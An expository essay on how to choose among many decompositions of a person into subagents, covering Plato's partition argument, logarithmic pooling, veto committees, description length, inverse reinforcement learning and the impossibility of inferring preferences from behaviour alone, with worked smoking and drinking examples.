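# Criteria for choosing one decomposition of a person into subagents

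## What a decomposition into subagents is, and why many fit the same person

A subagent is a part of a person, described as having its own goals and some influence on what the person does. The usual example is a smoker who wants to quit. One part wants a cigarette, another wants to end the habit, and whether the person smokes depends on how the two combine. An aggregation rule turns the subagents' preferences into one choice. A decomposition is a set of subagents and an aggregation rule that together reproduce the person's behaviour.

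A person's behaviour almost never determines a single decomposition, because sets of subagents with quite different wants can produce exactly the same choices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a person's parts to learn what the person wants or which part to help. Choosing a decomposition requires a criterion, which is a rule for preferring one decomposition to others that fit the behaviour equally well. The main candidates are prediction and compression, causal mechanism in the brain, stability under intervention, evolutionary function, and the person's own endorsement. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, holds that observation alone cannot settle the choice and that some assumption about values is also needed.

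### Plato's argument from conflict

Plato gives an early argument for inner parts in Book IV of the *Republic*, where Socrates divides the soul. Duncombe sets out the argument in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument, Republic IV 436b9–439c9*. A single thing cannot do two opposite things at once, in the same respect and toward the same object. Desiring something and rejecting it are opposites. Thirst is a desire simply for drink, not for hot drink or good drink. If someone is thirsty and at the same moment refuses to drink, that person both desires and rejects drink, so whatever does the desiring and rejecting is not a single thing. In *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, Brown reads Socrates as holding that the soul is still one as well as many.

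Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 to inferring separate parts from such a conflict. In a passage that Barry and Nally quote at the head of *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, he argued that two opposed desires are incompatible only in the sense that nobody can satisfy both, so the same thing can have both. If he is right, the refusal to drink is no evidence of a second part.

The better-known objection is that the argument, if accepted, yields too many parts. In Duncombe's example, a man's appetite wants a hot drink and rejects sweetness, and somebody offers him a drink that is both hot and sweet. His appetite now desires and rejects the same drink, so by Plato's principle it has two parts. The same argument can then divide each of those parts, using some other feature of the drink, and there is no obvious place to stop. Terry Penner and Julia Annas both raised this objection.

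Defenders of Plato reply that only some conflicts show that a person has separate parts. Some count only a clash between a desire and an aversion to having that desire, as when someone is disgusted at wanting meat. Others require a disagreement about what is good. Duncombe answers that thirst and its opposite relate only to drink, not to its heat or sweetness, so the division cannot repeat. Hendrik Lorenz, whose book is reviewed in *The brute within* (2008), takes the argument to show that reason, spirit and appetite have no parts of their own.

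Any of these replies may be a good reading of Plato, but the man hesitating over the hot, sweet drink behaves the same way under all of them. The number of parts he has depends on which conflicts we decide to count, and his hesitation doesn't determine which ones we should count.

### Splitting a person's choice probabilities

Suppose a smoker, at the end of a working day, takes a cigarette with probability 0.5, gum with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2. We can write this as P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It is one small part of the person's policy, the full map from situations to actions. We can describe each subagent in the same way, by the probabilities with which it would choose each option if it alone controlled the person.

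One way to combine such subagents is logarithmic pooling. Each subagent *i* has a weight β*ᵢ*, the weights add up to 1, and the person's probability for an option *o* is proportional to a product:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build a theory of subagents on the logarithmic pool. They focus on language models but also count human beings as compositions of subagents. They treat the logarithm of the probability a subagent gives an option as the subagent's utility for that option. The pool is the weighted average of these utilities, exponentiated and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because this rule multiplies probabilities, a subagent that gives an option almost no probability can nearly rule it out for the whole person.

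Their Theorem 11 applies to any P that gives every option positive probability. For any number of subagents from two upwards, and any weights of which at least two are positive, there are subagents that pool exactly to P and all differ from one another and from P. The proof works by choosing all but one of the subagents more or less freely, then solving for the last. With two subagents of equal weight, the second is proportional to P² divided by the first.

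If the first subagent is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), dividing the squares 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 by these numbers gives 0.3125, 0.9 and 0.4, which rescale to (0.19, 0.56, 0.25) for the second subagent. If the first is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) instead, the second is (0.71, 0.25, 0.04). Both pairs reproduce the smoker exactly, apart from rounding.

| | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
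| First pair, one part | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First pair, other part | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Second pair, one part | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second pair, other part | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A friend who wants to help "the part that wants to quit" should act differently depending on which pair they use. In the first pair, the only candidate is a part that mostly wants gum, so the friend should buy some. In the second, there is a part that mainly wants nothing at all, and it dislikes gum as much as cigarettes. The friend can't decide between these courses of action from any record of how often the smoker smokes, chews or abstains.

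Far more than two pairs of subagents fit the same person. With three options and equal weights, the first subagent has two free numbers, and almost any choice of them works. Letting the weights vary adds a third. In general, *n* subagents and *k* options leave (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) free numbers even with the weights fixed. Another theorem of Lee and colleagues shows that any list of parts chosen in advance can be completed to a decomposition of the person by adding two or more subagents, as long as each part on the list gives every option some probability. So choices of this kind can never refute the claim that a person contains a particular part of this sort.

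Watching the smoker for longer, in more situations, would not by itself narrow the choice of decomposition. The construction applies to each situation separately, so a longer record only gives more distributions to split. The record starts to narrow the choice once we add a requirement that links the situations, for instance that a part must keep the same wants at work and at home, and such a requirement is already the beginning of a criterion.

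One can also choose the aggregation rule. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities themselves, as if the person picked one subagent at random, according to the weights, and let it decide. With equal weights, the partner of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is then (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which is not very different from before. But (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) has no partner, because the partner would need a probability of −0.2 for taking nothing. A subagent that takes nothing 60 per cent of the time can have at most a third of the weight in a person who takes nothing 20 per cent of the time, whereas it could have half under the previous rule.

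### Does it help to require that every part gains?

A natural thought is that most of these decompositions are artificial and that some further condition would weed them out. Lee and colleagues study a condition of this sort, which they call strict unanimity: every subagent must do better, by its own lights, as a member of the whole than on its own. They measure this by the welfare gap,

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

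where both sums run over the options. The first sum is the subagent's expected utility when the person chooses, and the second is its expected utility when it chooses alone. Strict unanimity requires Δᵢ > 0 for every subagent. The condition has some appeal, since a set of parts that all gain from belonging together has a reason to stay together.

Both of the smoker's pairs fail. In natural logarithms the gaps are −0.62 and −0.28 for the first pair and −0.44 and −0.52 for the second. An identity in the paper explains much of this:

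Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, which measures how undecided a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and is never negative. So a subagent can gain only if it is more undecided than the person as a whole. The parts that people name tend to have strong, definite wishes, and such parts are usually less undecided than the whole person.

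For this smoker, no set of subagents passes, whatever their number or weights. Call log(Pᵢ/P) the tilt *h* of subagent *i*. The weighted tilts cancel out up to a constant, so at least one subagent has a tilt whose covariance with log P, taken under P, is zero or more. This subagent's tilt does not, on balance, shift probability away from the options the person already favours, and the subagent cannot gain. Move from P to Pᵢ along the path P·e^(*uh*), rescaled to sum to 1, with *u* running from 0 to 1. The welfare gap is minus the integral, along that path, of the sum of two terms, the covariance of *h* with log P and the variance of *h*. The covariance starts at zero or above and can fall no faster than the variance multiplied by the spread of log P, which for this smoker is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Since 0.92 is less than 1, the variance outweighs the fall over the whole path, and the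 gap cannot be positive. The same argument applies to anyone whose likeliest option is less than about 2.7 times as likely as their least likely one.

Whether a decomposition passes also depends on how one lists the options. Lee and colleagues prove that two distinct subagents can never both gain when there are only two options. If a person's evenings are recorded only as "smoked" or "did not smoke", no pair of distinct subagents will pass, even if some pair might have passed with a more detailed record.

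Decompositions of the required kind do exist for some people. For a much heavier smoker, with probabilities of about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), a construction from the paper gives two equally weighted subagents, (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1), and each gains about 0.13. Both subagents want a cigarette about nine times in ten and differ only in what they want the rest of the time, so neither is a part that wants to quit.

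Any strictly unanimous decomposition comes with infinitely many others, because two subagents can be changed in ways that compensate for each other. Suppose we multiply the first subagent's probability for gum by 1.2, divide the second's by 1.2, and rescale both. Their product changes only by a constant factor, so the person's choices stay the same. The subagents are now about (0.881, 0.118, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.0008, 0.100), with welfare gaps of 0.15 and 0.13. Factors such as 1.1 or 1.15 would also work, since the welfare gap varies continuously with a subagent's probabilities and therefore stays above zero under small enough changes. The paper does show that near-copies of the person generally fail the test, which rules out one trivial family. But strict unanimity still allows no decomposition of the first smoker and a continuum of decompositions of the second.

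### Committees with a veto

Logarithmic pooling assumes that the person has a probability for every option. Another tradition starts from preferences and allows some of them to be missing. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best, but who will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. This person is not indifferent between the two, since an indifferent person would swap freely. An ordinary utility function, which gives each option a single score that decides every choice, cannot describe these preferences.

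A committee of two can describe these preferences. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms, and the person accepts a change only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for the pizza, and it is finite whenever the number of options is finite. Wentworth also extends the model to people whose preferences depend on how they reached their present state, by treating that history as a hidden part of the state. Human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, and he hypothesises that people approximate such committees in most situations.

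Choosing the smallest committee does not settle who its members are. A third smoker sticks with whatever he has. Whether he is given a cigarette, gum or nothing, he will not switch to either of the other two. A committee of two can produce this behavior if its members rank the three options in exactly opposite orders, because whatever the change, one of them will object. Three different pairs fit him equally well. One member may rank the options cigarette, gum, nothing; gum, cigarette, nothing; or cigarette, nothing, gum, while the other ranks them in reverse. In the third pair, neither member's first choice is to have nothing.

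Fewer decompositions fit a person when we also know their preferences over gambles. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, study preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory except completeness, which requires every two options to be comparable. They show that a set of utility functions represents such preferences, much like a committee. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They also show that the set is unique "in a well defined sense".

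In the pizza example, gambles can distinguish two committees that behave identically when outcomes are certain. The first is the committee of two single-minded members. In the second, both members like both toppings and differ only in their favourite. One assigns plain, mushroom, pepperoni and both toppings utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other swaps the two middle values. The person is then offered a lottery in place of a pepperoni pizza, with a 0.9 probability of both toppings and a 0.1 probability of plain cheese. On the first committee, the pepperoni member objects because the chance of getting pepperoni falls from 1 to 0.9. On the second, both members expect to gain, so the person accepts.

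The uniqueness therefore belongs to the set of utility functions a committee generates, not to the committee's members. With a finite list of options, two committees agree on every lottery exactly when they generate the same closed family of utility functions by scaling, by adding members' utilities together and by adding constants. For example, adding a third member whose utility is the average of the other two changes nothing, since it objects only when one of them already does. Scaling matters more for anyone who wants to help the person, because doubling one member's utilities changes no decision, and so we can't tell from the person's choices whether one member's loss is larger than another's gain. One could admit only members that are not mixtures of others, which in favourable cases does pick out a definite list, but that rule is itself a criterion and needs a defence like any other.

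### What a criterion has to do

A criterion must first of all narrow the choice of decompositions. It has to distinguish a decomposition in which a smoker has a part that mainly wants gum from one in which the smoker has a part that mainly wants nothing, because the two call for different help. It need not always leave exactly one decomposition, and it may be reasonable to treat two that differ only in the third decimal place as the same.

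A criterion must also apply to evidence that somebody could gather. The theorems on pooling take the person's probabilities as given and return sets of numbers, and Lee and colleagues state that such a set need not be interpretable by humans or correspond to any identifiable mechanism. A criterion has to connect the numbers with future choices, brain recordings, the effects of a drug or a course of therapy, the history of the species, or what the person says on reflection. The same difficulty arises in splitting behaviour into a single set of wants and a faulty way of pursuing them.

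A criterion must also give a reason to heed the part it selects. In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (2021), moridinamael supposes that an AI system could see all of a person's subagents, and asks which of them it should try to satisfy. Some, like an inner two-year-old who wants instant obedience, probably deserve little weight. Others, like the sexual or competitive ones, look disreputable but matter a great deal to people. moridinamael tentatively proposes scoring each subagent by asking how all the others would feel if it got its way and adding up the answers, perhaps weighted by the suffering involved. The AI would then ignore subagents with very low scores.

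The proposal must start with a list of subagents, and the choice of list can decide the result. Under logarithmic pooling, replacing the part that craves cigarettes with ten identical copies that split its weight does not change the smoker's behavior. If the poll gives each subagent one vote, though, the craving now has ten. A rule against duplicates would prevent this, but it would not determine which of the two pairs in the table to use. Choosing between them requires a reason to think that one pair describes the smoker better, and a further reason to think that belonging to the better description gives a part some claim on the friend's help.

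## Choosing the decomposition that predicts and compresses best

One reason to prefer a decomposition is that it gives a shorter account of what the person does. Minimum description length turns this idea into a procedure. Imagine a sender who must transmit a record of someone's choices to a receiver who already knows the situations the person was in. The sender first states a model of the person and then states the choices in a code built from that model. A choice to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so something expected half the time costs one bit and something expected one time in eight costs three. In the notation of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the description length is

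L = min over θ of [ L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, L(θ) is the number of bits needed to state them, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the choices *y* in the situations *x*. The second term is small when the model predicts the choices well, so the formula favors models that predict well and whose settings take few bits to state.

Extra subagents nearly always reduce the second term, because a model with more parts can fit the record more closely. They also increase the first term, because the sender has to describe what each part wants and when, or how strongly, it affects the outcome. Adding a subagent is justified only if it saves more bits on the choices than its description requires.

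### A thousand decisions about a drink

Suppose a man has 1,000 opportunities to have a drink, 500 by day and 500 in the evening. He takes 50 of the daytime ones (10 per cent) and 350 of the evening ones (70 per cent).

The simplest model gives him a single yes rate of 40 per cent. Each yes then takes 1.32 bits and each no 0.74, so the whole record takes 971 bits. The sender must also state the rate. A rate estimated from 1,000 choices is uncertain by about 1/√1000, so distinguishing about 32 values is enough, which takes 5 bits. The total is 976 bits.

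A model with one rate for the day and another for the evening needs about 4.5 bits for each rate, but encoding the choices now takes only 675 bits. The total falls by 292 bits to 684. If the man keeps choosing the same way, his future choices will take an average of 0.68 bits each under this model and 0.97 under the first.

| Model | Bits for the rates | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
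| One rate | 5.0 | 971.0 | 976 |
| Day and evening | 9.0 | 675.1 | 684 |
| Day, early evening, late evening | 12.5 | 675.1 | 688 |
| A separate part for every choice | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The third row divides the evening in two although the man drinks at the same rate in both halves. The extra rate costs 3.5 bits and saves nothing. It would start to pay if he said yes to 187 of 250 early offers and 163 of 250 late ones, roughly 75 and 65 per cent. The last row takes the multiplication of parts to its limit, with 1,000 subagents who each control one decision and always say yes or always say no. This model fits perfectly and is no shorter than the bare list of what he did. (None of the totals includes the few bits needed to say that the hour is what divides the choices, which hardly matter beside a saving of 292.)

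### Two subagents, or one man whose taste varies with the hour

We can describe the man as two subagents who take turns, a sober one who governs by day and a convivial one who governs in the evening, or as one agent whose taste for drink rises after dark. Both descriptions contain the same two rates, tie them to the same clock, and give every choice the same probability. Their lengths can differ only in the bits that announce which format the sender is using. If sender and receiver have agreed on a menu with both formats, picking either one takes a single bit and both descriptions come to 685 bits, so length gives no reason to prefer two subagents to one agent.

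The 292 bits are therefore good evidence that the hour matters to this man's drinking, but they are no evidence that he consists of two subagents.

A committee does slightly worse because the sender has to state the two members' rates as well as their weights. Suppose an abstainer who would drink 5 per cent of the time and a drinker who would drink 95 per cent of the time are both present at all hours, and combine by the logarithmic pooling described earlier. Giving the drinker about 13 per cent of the weight by day and 64 per cent in the evening reproduces the record. A committee with rates of 3.17 and 98.26 per cent would fit equally well with suitable weights. It ranks below the first committee only because its numbers take longer to write in decimal notation, so the ranking is not evidence about the man.

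A more complex model might compress a more detailed record better. If the drinker poured his wine away every morning and bought more every evening, a model with morning and evening subagents working against each other would predict purchases that a table of drinking rates would miss. But a single agent whose preferences change twice a day could behave in exactly the same way.

### When is a pattern real?

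Some philosophers would say that a tie of this kind leaves nothing further to find out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends the reality of beliefs and desires with the example of a printed frame of 900 black or white dots, which form five black bars with some random errors. Sending every dot separately takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, plus a short description of the bars. On Dennett's view, the bars are a real pattern because some description of the dots is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list.

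This test admits more patterns than minimum description length does. The drinker's single rate passes it, at 976 bits against 1,000, and so do his two rates. Dennett accepts that more than one pattern can pass. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both may get rich, and which pattern to use depends on how much harm errors do and how much calculation the observer can manage.

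Jones and Brown then interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones does not. If she does, Jones may still dismiss it as noise, just as Brown dismissed his wrong guesses about whether she would order steak or lobster. If the two have equally good records over the long run, Dennett says that "nothing deeper would settle the issue". Jerry Fodor, by contrast, holds that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in the structures of the brain. Someone who agrees with Fodor will want to look inside the drinker's head before deciding how many agents he contains, whereas a follower of Dennett can say that one agent and two are equally good descriptions and choose the more convenient.

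The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applies the intentional stance to agents made of agents, such as a corporation and its departments. In a published conversation with the language model Claude, he says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents a real higher-level agent. His working test is whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent, and he is interested in systems where it is useful to model both the whole and its parts this way.

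Usefulness at one level does not guarantee it at the other. In a toy model from a commenter on the conversation, a decision shows intent if some belief and utility function make it the single best decision. Two players who each toss a fair coin can both have intent if each thinks the other's move depends on his own. But the pair has no intent, because no goal makes tossing coins the uniquely best joint plan.

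Another commenter doubts that the test supports subagents in people. This commenter says that the idea of a mind as several agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that although one can model a mind that way, the model is not very useful. The drinker's record supports this. His two rates and the time are enough to predict whether he will accept a drink, and calling the rates "agents" adds nothing to the prediction. An agent description would help if it let us predict what he does in situations that the rates do not cover.

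### Testing whether something is an agent at all

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by its response to each input, and an agent by its goal, from which they work out what it should do. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to compare how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A Go-playing neural network is much easier to describe by the goal of winning than by a long list of weights.

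Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some errors. The table gives the code lengths of four paths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), where lower is better.

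| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Changes balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |

In the last row, the triangle first heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. An agent with one fixed goal explains this path worse than the device does, at 92.1 nats. The figure of 30.3 nats is for an agent that may change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step *t*. If the agent never changes its goal, allowing for changes adds at most log(t + 1) nats, or about 6 after 500 steps.

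Orseau and colleagues treat the last path as one agent changing its mind. The calculation would be the same if a green-seeking agent took over from a magenta-seeking one halfway. It therefore gives strong evidence that the triangle pursues goals, with odds of about 700 trillion to one against the device, but it does not show how many agents are pursuing them.

### Inferring several goals from behaviour

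Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function, a statement of what someone wants, from what they do. Its founders, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more simply than a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many reward functions can yield the same behaviour. These include ones with every want reversed, if we assume the person chooses the actions that satisfy those wants least.

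Most early methods looked for a single reward function. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the behaviour into groups, so that a much simpler reward function can explain each one. The difficulty is deciding how many groups to have. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, leave the number open by using a Dirichlet process mixture. For each run of behaviour, the method first weights every existing group by the number of other runs in it, and gives a fixed weight, α, to starting a new group. It then combines these weights with how probable each group's reward function makes the run. A run can always start a new group, but the initial weights favour groups that already contain many runs.

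One of their experiments used three runs of the video game *Mario Bros* from each of four players. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and a player called "speedy Gonzales" avoided both and headed for the end of the level. The method received the 12 runs without the players' names, along with eight features of the game, such as whether Mario had just collected a coin.

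The method found five groups. It put the expert's three runs in one group and speedy Gonzales's three runs in another. One of the coin collector's runs joined the expert's group. The enemy killer's runs split into a group of two, with a reward of −1.00 for collecting a coin, and a group of one, with a reward of −0.42. Choi and Kim count only the misplaced coin collector run as an error, but if each group is supposed to represent one player, splitting the enemy killer's runs is also an error. An older method did worse, finding three groups even when it was allowed up to eight.

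This is a respectable result for sorting runs by playing style. But if one versatile player had produced the same 12 runs in four different moods, the method would have returned the same groups, because its input would have been the same. It therefore cannot distinguish between four people, four subagents of one person, and one person who enjoys variety. The method also assumes that the goal stays fixed within each run, so it could not detect a smoker changing his mind halfway through an evening.

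Recent work drops this last assumption. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts methods with several hidden intentions among the most notable recent advances in applying inverse reinforcement learning to animals and people. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) apply one such method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, a player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. The researchers group players by the pattern of their contributions over time, then fit a model in which each player switches between hidden reward functions from round to round.

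For the ten-round games they chose two intentions, one cooperative and one defecting. Adding the second intention gave the largest improvement in predicting choices held back from the fitting, 0.66 in log-likelihood. They report that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rose by 75.2 at the same step. BIC is roughly twice a two-part description length in nats, and lower is usually better. If the figure follows that convention, the second intention made the description about 54 bits longer. Compression would then favor one intention and prediction two, although the two criteria agreed about the drinker.

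The study's most novel group, the "Switchers", makes up 21.4 per cent of the players. In the fitted model, they change intention with a probability of 39 to 48 per cent in every round. If this probability were exactly 50 per cent, a player's present intention would not help predict the next one, and the model would make the same predictions as a model with a single policy that averages the two. A second intention therefore improves the predictions least for the players who seem most divided. Hausladen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the switching as a distinct way of making decisions, a kind of continuous experimentation. They also found that Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, which they think may reflect early uncertainty that experience resolves.

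Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network to estimate the probability of each intention at every step from the history so far. Their model predicted held-out behaviour best in all their tests, and they suggest that discrete goal switching is present in both biological and artificial agents. The predictions support the claim that history matters. However, any mixture of intentions with history-dependent weights is also a single history-dependent policy, which one agent with a changeable reward function could follow.

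### Counting the orderings behind a person's choices

Economists have asked a similar question without probabilities. Suppose we know what a person would choose from every menu that can be drawn from *N* options. An ordinary rational chooser has one ordering of the options and always takes the highest one available. Other people make choices that no single ordering can explain. In a well-known example, a diner takes chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but takes steak when it also offers frog's legs. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain such choices with as few orderings as possible, applying one of them to each menu. The diner needs two, perhaps because frog's legs on the menu are a sign of a good kitchen.

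They prove that *N* − 1 orderings are always enough. Let *b* be the person's choice from the full menu. For each other option *a*, write an ordering with *a* first and *b* second. If the person chooses *a* from some menu, the ordering with *a* first explains the choice. If the person chooses *b* from a smaller menu, some option *x* is missing, and the ordering with *x* first and *b* second explains the choice.

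As *N* grows, the proportion of ways of choosing that can be explained with fewer than *N* − 1 orderings tends to zero. An explanation with *N* − 1 orderings explains very little, because it invents almost one preference for every option the person might pick. The minimum number also doesn't determine what the orderings are. In the construction above, the order below second place is arbitrary, so with 16 options each of the 15 orderings could be completed in 14! ways, about 87 billion.

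The number of orderings a decomposition uses also differs from the number of bits needed to describe it. Representing the choices of someone who always buys the second-cheapest wine takes log₂ *N* orderings, rounded up, where *N* is the number of wines on the full list. For 16 wines, that makes four orderings. One ordering of 16 wines takes about 44 bits to state, and four take 177. The sender would also need a rule to say which ordering governs each of the 65,519 menus with at least two wines. Stating the price ranking once and adding "take the second" is far shorter, so description length favours one buyer with a simple rule over four subagents who take turns.

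A voter who always chooses the median candidate on a left–right scale is a harder case. With 100 candidates, explaining this voter's choices takes more than 40 orderings. Kalai and colleagues concede that this explanation is not intuitive, and suggest that it may be better to describe the voter as trying to balance two opposed rationales in every choice. Their method cannot find this pair because it allows only one ordering to govern each choice. The number of subagents therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and a poorly chosen rule here gives more than 40 subagents instead of two.

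*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* allows several utility functions to influence the same choice. It shows that if the rule for combining them does not depend on the scale of the utilities, a person generically needs at most five "reasons", or selves, for every "mistake", which is roughly a departure from what a single ordering would allow. Tying the number of selves to how irregular the person is seems right, but the bound still allows fifteen selves for someone with three mistakes.

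### Rare commitments and frequent habits

Besides producing ties, choosing by description length can leave out something that matters greatly to the person. Suppose the drinker's brother died of drink, and he never drinks on the evening of the anniversary. He regards this as one of the most important things about himself. His record of 500 evenings, with one offer per evening, includes two anniversaries. Under the two-rate model, each refusal takes 1.74 bits to encode, so adding a part that honours the anniversary saves about 3.5 bits, but specifying one day out of 365 takes 8.5 bits. The shortest description therefore omits the commitment and treats both refusals as ordinary evenings on which he did not feel like a drink. He would have to keep his promise for at least five years before including the part made the description shorter.

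Jones's account leaves out Ella's suicide for much the same reason. Description length depends on how often a pattern helps predict choices and how surprising those choices would otherwise be. It gives a choice no extra weight when a life depends on it. The Dirichlet process makes the omission more likely, because it gives a goal that has appeared once a third of the prior weight of a goal that has appeared three times.

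One could fairly object that the sender is using the wrong code. If sender and receiver already shared a list of eight kinds of special day, including anniversaries of a death, and knew the dates, picking out the right one would take only three bits, and two refusals would be enough. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) confirms that there is considerable freedom in specifying a two-part code. Universal codes reduce the problem because they are never more than a constant longer than any other two-part code. The constant soon stops mattering for behaviour that recurs thousands of times, but a commitment that someone acts on once a year saves so few bits that the constant can determine whether the decomposition includes it. The result then depends on which special days someone chose to list beforehand.

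Frequent habits, by contrast, can easily qualify as subagents. Suppose that 100 of the man's 500 evening offers come while he is watching television, and that he accepts 98 of them without much thought. He accepts 252 of the other 400. Treating the television evenings separately saves 46 bits on the choices, while encoding the extra rate takes about 3 bits and identifying the occasions takes a few more. On the turn-taking reading, he now has a television subagent, which is much better supported by this criterion than the part of him that remembers his brother.

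The agent-or-device test offers a partial defence. Reaching for a glass whenever the television is on resembles the triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall, and a simple reaction may describe it better than a goal does. We could then keep the habit in the model without calling it a subagent. But we can only tell a reaction from a goal on occasions when they lead to different behaviour, such as an evening when the wine is in the cellar, and the record may contain none unless somebody changes the man's surroundings. The test also doesn't help with the anniversary. We could give the anniversary more influence by weighting each choice by how much it matters to him before adding up the bits, but we can't get those weights from counting how often he drinks.

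## Whether simplicity can find what a person wants

The drinker refuses most drinks by day and accepts most of them in the evening. Even if he is a single agent, these choices don't show what he wants. He may want to stay sober but lose his resolve after dark, or he may want wine every evening and drink it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that choosing the simpler explanation does not settle such questions, because the simplest explanations of human behaviour are generally absurd as accounts of what people want.

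### Splitting a policy into wants and a way of pursuing them

They describe a person by two components. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

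They also suppose that the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. If the observer still can't tell what the person wants, watching for longer won't help. (Their proofs cover policies with no randomness and no memory, which is a severe simplification, but they say that the results carry over to other policies.)

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. The drinker's behaviour is therefore compatible with his wanting sobriety, wine, or something unrelated to drinking. His behaviour does restrict which planners can be paired with each reward function. If he wants sobriety, for example, his planner must be one that fails in the evening.

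The same trade-off appears in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the preferences of simulated agents walking between restaurants on a small grid. The inference worked well, but it allowed for only six planners, none of them perverse. Even then, some conclusions left two possibilities open, such as that the agent either made very noisy choices or was naive.

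Fully specifying the planner greatly narrows the answer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if we assume a person chooses optimally apart from a known kind of noise, we can identify the reward function up to a "potential", a credit attached to each situation. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for entering a pub and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it. The two cancel over an evening that starts and ends at home, so a man who plans ahead will make the same choices as before. This remaining ambiguity is fairly harmless as long as his surroundings stay the same.

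Researchers can also fix the reward and infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a serving player who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If the form of the player's beliefs is also restricted, researchers can infer from the serves what the player thinks the chances are. In each of these cases, though, they can infer one component from behaviour because they have assumed another.

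A helper that assumes the wrong reward function can leave a person much worse off. Suppose a helper controls whether a man drinks on each of ten evenings, and the man's reward is either +1 for drinking and −1 for abstaining, or exactly the reverse. The helper's regret is the best total reward available minus the total the man gets. If he drinks every evening, the regret is 0 under the first reward function and 20 under the second. If he drinks on five evenings, it is 10 under both. The two regrets always add up to 20, so no plan can guarantee a regret below 10. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

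One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the conference version of the paper, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved a very similar theorem. The reviewer thought the more important contribution was the claim that simplicity doesn't help.

### Three explanations that fit everyone

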